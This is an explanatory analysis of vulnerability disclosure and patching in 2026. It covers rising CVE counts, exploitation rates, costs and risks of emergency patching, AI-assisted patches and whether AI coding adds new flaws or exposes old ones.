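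Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, as Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. It is hard to tell from outside how many are vulnerable, because distributors often fix an old version without changing its main version number. A server that reports an old version may be safe, and its owner may not know whether it is.

Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline as a precaution, and government bodies in the Netherlands and Finland took down websites. Many NHS trusts had also shut systems down as a precaution during WannaCry. These shutdowns are a correlated failure too, since one flaw made many organisations stop working at the same time, even though no attacker had reached them.

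### What fast patching costs

PHP2Shell came in a year that had already seen a record number of repairs. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July monthly release, and that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. If each contractor costs $150,000 a year, the bank would spend $150 million a year on them. Other banks have to do much of the same work on their own systems, even where they run the same software.

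More patches also mean more chances to break something:

| Chance that one fix breaks something important | 100 fixes in a month | 622 fixes in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 46% |

The failure rates are invented and no firm uses everything Microsoft makes, but in the table, the chance of a bad month rises from 1% to 46% if fixes become more frequent and hurried testing also makes each one riskier. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so a firm that urgently needs one fix has to accept the others.

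In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and Apple within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report and write that the outages suggest the rush to patch is breaking things. They do not give a cause for any of the five outages, so on their evidence patching is only a possible cause of each.

Five outages in a week are, by themselves, weak evidence that emergency patching was the cause. If 500 organisations are prominent enough for their outages to make the news, and each has a newsworthy outage once every two years, there will be about five in an ordinary week. Reporters are also more likely to group outages together when they have a theory that connects them. Emergency patching is still a plausible cause, because a hurried security change caused Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025. The five organisations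 could settle the question by publishing accounts as detailed as Cloudflare's.

On 17 November, during the same run of outages, the New York Times reported a serious flaw in Java, which it said about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. A flaw in Java itself, unlike Log4Shell, could affect programs that share no other component, just as PHP2Shell affected both WordPress and its competitors.

Firms can reduce the danger of fast patching by rushing only the fixes for systems that strangers can reach over the internet, and releasing the rest in stages after normal testing. The security company Huntress gave similar advice about PHP. But a flaw nobody can exploit this month may become exploitable later, as the one in PHP did, so the slower fixes still need a deadline.

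### Patches that AI helped to write

AI might relieve some of this strain by writing patches as well as finding flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* measured how often coding agents already write security patches. Its researchers collected all 35,774 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. Advisories often link to the code change that fixed the flaw, so the researchers searched those changes for signs of a coding agent and checked the matches by hand.

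Of the 469 advisories found, 448 linked to a change that explicitly credited AI, and the other 21 linked to changes that only added settings or instructions for an agent. Two dated from 2024, 36 from 2025, and 431 from the first nine months of 2026. Their share of all advisories rose from 0.05% in 2024 to 4.1% in 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September. These shares are probably too low, like other counts that rely on traces of AI, partly because some projects lose the AI credit when they merge a change.

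Programmers do not seem to reserve AI for trivial repairs. About 53% of the vulnerabilities were high or critical in severity, compared with 50% for other advisories from the same months. But the linked change is sometimes a test or another edit made alongside the repair, and the researchers did not measure whether the AI-assisted patches worked. That would require tracking how many needed a second patch and comparing the result with patches that people wrote alone, since people also get repairs wrong, especially in a hurry.

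In 2024, PHP's developers had several possible repairs for a problem and could not choose between them. Choosing one meant judging how much disruption millions of websites should accept, so writing patches faster would not have solved the problem. PHP's security team now uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

Warnings about patches are now slower to arrive too. By late September, GitHub had reviewed 10,492 advisories published in 2026, about three times as many as in any full year from 2023 to 2025. Its reviews trigger automatic alerts to projects that use the flawed component. For advisories that came from the projects themselves, the median wait for a review was about ten hours between mid-2022 and August 2025, but six days for those published in the same months as the AI-assisted fixes, most of them in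 2026. A programmer who relies on these alerts may therefore not hear of a patch until nearly a week after attackers can start studying it.

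## Whether AI coding is adding serious vulnerabilities or exposing old ones

The CVE catalogue opened in 1999 and reached its 100,000th entry in April 2018 (Rapid7, *CVE 100K*, 2018). In 2026, publishers added another 100,222 by the afternoon of 13 November, according to a VulnCheck count cited in Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

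Far more vulnerabilities have been recorded in 2026 than forecasters expected. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted about 59,000 CVE entries for the year, and in June it raised that to about 66,000, according to Salivio's *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (2026). FIRST's forecasters also told Computer Weekly in February that there was a 10% chance of more than 118,000. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 109,348 by 5 December, and at November's pace the year will end at about 124,000.

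### Why the total does not count new flaws

A CVE entry gives the date when someone published the flaw, which may be decades after a programmer wrote it. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 increase to people searching code with AI, and the timing fits. In Epoch AI's data, the monthly total stayed between 3,000 and 5,500 throughout 2025, then rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,001 in October. Flaws usually take years to come to light, so newly written ones would not have raised the total this quickly. The rise does fit the sharp improvement in search tools in the spring.

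The number of organisations that can issue CVE numbers also grew, from just over 400 in 2024 to more than 460 a year later (SecurityWeek, *CISA*, 2025). Some assign a number to almost every bug. The Linux kernel's developers, who began issuing numbers in February 2024, do so on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", which made them the third-largest publisher of 2025, according to Jericho's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some issuers have been clearing backlogs, and that many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

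However, new issuers cannot explain most of the recent jump. Epoch AI (2026) looked separately at 21 established organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Linux. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, these organisations had never published more than about 490 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The list of organisations did not change, so the rise must come from more searching, more flaws or a change in what they choose to publish.

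After an earlier jump, in 2017, Rapid7 (2018) asked whether researchers had become much better at finding flaws or software had suddenly become worse, and concluded that neither was entirely true. FIRST's forecasters do not think the 2026 rise points to a broad decline in software quality.

Some of the new entries do describe new flaws, though. Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted 495 entries in the first half of 2026 for OpenClaw, an AI assistant whose developers relied heavily on AI. OpenClaw first appeared in late 2025, so its flaws must be recent. The 495 entries are about 1.4% of the half-year's total, which is a lot for one young project but small compared with the overall increase.

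### How many flaws attackers used

Counts of exploited flaws should be a better guide to danger, but they disagree because they include different things. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's list is much longer because it draws on dozens of sources and includes any flaw newly reported as exploited, whatever its age. It added 884 flaws in 2025, but only 47.7% of them, about 420, had identifiers from 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026).

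The table gives each count as a monthly rate so that a partial year can be compared with a full one. It also shows the growth in all CVE entries for comparison, based on Epoch AI's monthly figures.

| Who counted | Earlier count | 2026 count | Change in monthly rate | Change in all CVE entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 in 2025 | 141 in January to August | +67% | +79% |
| VulnCheck | 884 in 2025 | 495 in January to June | +12% | +46% |
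| Recorded Future | 161 in January to June 2025 | 215 in January to June | +34% | +48% |
| Rapid7 | About 40 in April to June 2025 | 40 in April to June | About 0% | +74% |

The last two rows use figures from the security companies Recorded Future (2026) and Rapid7 (2026). In every row, exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure. Garrity (2026) calculates in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the flaws VulnCheck lists as exploited fell from 2.7% of new CVE entries in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

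Since then the share has held at about 1.4%, but a constant share still means attackers are using twice as many flaws if the total doubles. Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's count for the year as 1,363 by mid-November. That is 868 more in four and a half months, or about 190 a month compared with 83 before. The jump may have been more sudden, because Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges VulnCheck's list with several others, had only 674 by the end of August. Either attackers exploited far more flaws in the autumn, or VulnCheck added a large batch of older cases.

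Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate the share of published flaws that attackers exploit. That share falls when an issuer starts numbering thousands of minor bug fixes, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed. Attackers may also take months or years to use a flaw, so recent entries look safer than they will turn out to be. Garrity partly avoids both problems by counting only the flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Up to June, the extra disclosures had brought almost no increase in flaws exploited that quickly.

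Over the same six months, the number of entries with high or critical severity scores rose 74% from a year earlier, from 9,679 to 16,799. They make up 50% of Epoch AI's total for the year to 5 December, up from 41% in 2025. The scores do help predict attacks. Zero Day Clock finds that attackers use about 2.7% of critical flaws within 90 days, and 0.92% of high ones. So a 74% rise in serious flaws should have produced many more early attacks. Perhaps owners patched the new flaws in time, or the flaws were harder to use than their scores implied. The scores may also be inflated, since Claude rated far more of its findings high or critical than maintainers did.

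### The flaws that AI finds

About half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's data allow remote code execution (Markovic 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*), a higher share than among other flaws (Kovacs 2026, *Google*). But people wrote most of the code that AI searched. The share also depends on which programs people choose to search. Someone with a limited budget will sensibly search programs that strangers can reach over the internet, and will report the worst results first.

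So far, attackers have exploited flaws found with AI help at about the same rate as flaws overall. Garrity matched 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

A single case can still be serious. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that was disclosed in February. Google's researchers found that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more groups within a week. Google thinks attackers are using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of programs, and it attributes the 2026 rise in exploitation more to this kind of quick work on disclosed flaws than to new zero-days. If so, disclosure has become riskier for anyone who patches slowly, whether a person or an AI wrote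 the code.

### Volume, density and review

The number of serious flaws that reach users is the amount of code released, times the number of serious flaws per line, times the share that review and testing miss. Suppose a company's programmers write 100 serious flaws a year and review and testing catch 80%, so 20 reach users. If AI doubles the amount of code and nothing else changes, there are 200 flaws and 40 reach users. To get back to 20, review and testing would have to catch 90%, or the code as a whole would have to average half as many flaws per line.

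Raising review's catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of bugs it misses. How much better review has to get depends on how much more code people use. The developers who adopted every kind of AI tool published 30% more releases, and review would have to catch 85% of bugs to keep the number it misses constant. At the company that told its engineers to double their pull requests, the total rose 3.1-fold, which would require a catch rate of 94%. Lines of code rose about 17-fold among the adopters, which would require 99%. Much of that extra code was probably never released, so 85% and 94% are more realistic.

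AI review could provide the improvement. Suppose an AI reviewer found 70% of the 200 flaws, about the share that models found in their own code in a study by Sun and colleagues, and programmers fixed everything it found. Sixty flaws would remain. If people then caught 80% of those, 12 would get through, fewer than before AI.

But this assumes that people and AI miss different things. The 60 flaws the AI missed may be the subtle ones, and if people catch only half of them, 30 escape. The danger is greater when the same model writes and reviews the code, because a gap in its knowledge can cause both the mistake and the failure to notice it. Ariane 5's backup unit similarly had the same mistake as the active one. And at the company above, people reviewed a shrinking share of changes, so AI review was partly replacing human review.

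### Old flaws going out, new flaws coming in

The number of flaws in released software at the end of a year is the number at the start, plus those programmers added, minus those maintainers removed. CVE entries track removals more closely than additions because maintainers usually publish a flaw when they fix it. Disclosures can therefore rise steeply while software gets safer.

Suppose the world's software contains a million flaws. Programmers introduce 50,000 a year, and researchers find 5% of the flaws present at the start of each year, also 50,000, so the total is stable. Then AI triples the share that researchers find to 15%, and maintainers fix everything reported. The table shows what happens next if programmers go on introducing 50,000 flaws a year, and if AI coding doubles that to 100,000.

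| Year | Disclosed, 50,000 new flaws a year | Flaws left | Disclosed, 100,000 new flaws a year | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 150,000 | 900,000 | 150,000 | 950,000 |
| 2 | 135,000 | 815,000 | 142,500 | 907,500 |
| 3 | 122,000 | 743,000 | 136,000 | 871,000 |
| 5 | 102,000 | 629,000 | 126,000 | 815,000 |

Disclosures triple in the first year of both versions, and the number of remaining flaws falls in both, even where AI has doubled the supply of new ones. That number would rise only if the supply of new flaws more than tripled, because searching has tripled. In the second year, disclosures differ by only about 5% between the two versions, too little to detect in real data. Over the long run, disclosures settle at the rate at which programmers introduce flaws, so the yearly total will eventually indicate that rate, but this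 may take five years or more.

The result depends on maintainers fixing the flaws that researchers find. If they fixed only a third of the 150,000, they would remove 50,000 in the first year, the same as before AI, and the total would not fall even if new flaws were added no faster than before. Somebody would also know about many of the unfixed flaws, which is worse than if they had stayed undiscovered.

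### The case that AI coding is making software less safe

Today's CVE counts would look much the same even if AI coding were doing serious damage. If the flaws that agents wrote in 2025 and 2026 take as long to surface as those in npm packages did, most will not appear in the CVE catalogue until about 2030. Many will never appear, because CVE entries mostly cover software that other people install. A flaw in a company's own website, or in one of the thousands of applications that amateurs have built with AI, usually gets no CVE number.

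The amount of code has grown faster than the number of people who review it. Agents also copy old flaws into new code, and in Endor Labs' September test, even the best agents reproduced known flaws more than half the time.

KnowBe4's *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, an opinion piece on a security company's blog, predicts that AI-written bugs will spread across far more programs than the Log4j bug did. It gives no data for this prediction, but the repeated database mistake in applications built with Lovable is a small example of such spread. The piece also argues that AI will remove simple bugs but add complicated ones as programs interact in more ways.

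### The case that AI is making software safer

AI is now helping maintainers find and remove old flaws in widely used software such as Firefox, Linux and OpenSSL. Flaws like these led to the mass breaches of 2014 to 2023, and attackers now have fewer of them left to find.

The benefits of AI review are also hard to see in the counts. If a model catches a flaw before release, nobody publishes a CVE entry or has to install a patch. A company can run these checks on every change, including those its staff have no time to read. AI-written code is improving too. The best score in Endor Labs' tests more than doubled between April and September 2026, and nothing suggests that it has reached a limit. Francis deSouza, who runs Google's security business, expects developers to build AI flaw-finding into their everyday work and software to become harder to exploit than ever. In *Defending Your Enterprise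 When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), he also warns of a dangerous period before that, while defenders are still repairing existing software.

Repair is the weak point in this case, because maintainers are already overloaded. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants at a July conference asked organisations that depend on open-source software to give its maintainers money, expertise and patches.

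AI coding may be adding serious vulnerabilities to some software while exposing old ones in other software. Mozilla has paid staff to fix what AI finds in Firefox, so Firefox is probably getting safer. An application that one person built with AI has nobody to find or fix its flaws. Shared components matter most for mass failures. The worst outcome would be a shared component that agents now write quickly but that has too few maintainers to review the code or fix reported flaws.

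### Data that would decide

The most useful missing fact is the age of each flaw. If AI is mainly exposing old flaws, most new CVE entries should trace back to code from before 2025. If AI coding is adding many new ones, the share from recent code should rise quickly, even after adjusting for the amount of recent code. An entry often lists the affected versions, which gives a rough age. Linux kernel entries usually also name the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixed it. Most other entries are harder to trace, which is why Georgia Tech's tracker could check only about a quarter of the catalogue.

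It is harder to tell from the code itself whether AI wrote it, but the companies that sell AI coding tools have better records. Data like Microsoft's on when developers adopted AI could show whether their code had more flaws per line afterwards.

Nobody collects the measure closest to actual harm, which would be the number of exploited flaws per unit of code in use. Most makers of free components do not know who uses them, as the Log4j response showed. Records of attacks are also incomplete. Zero Day Clock's data come partly from decoy machines on the internet, which have recorded attacks on 45% of the known exploited flaws in network devices but only 2% of those in operating systems.

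Even the existing records are becoming less complete. NIST (2026), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to routinely add details such as severity scores and affected products to new entries. It did this for nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but that number would cover only 38% of the entries published by early December 2026. It now prioritizes entries that meet certain criteria and leaves the rest for later.

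Researchers could learn a good deal without waiting for better records. They could run the same AI search on code that comparable projects released in 2022 and in 2026, have people check the results, and compare serious flaws per thousand lines. Using the same search for both years would remove the effect of better searching, which distorts every yearly count. They would need the 2022 code as released, because maintainers have since fixed some of it, and would have to make sure the model had not memorised those fixes. The study would cost far less than the searches AI companies already run, but no one appears to have published one.
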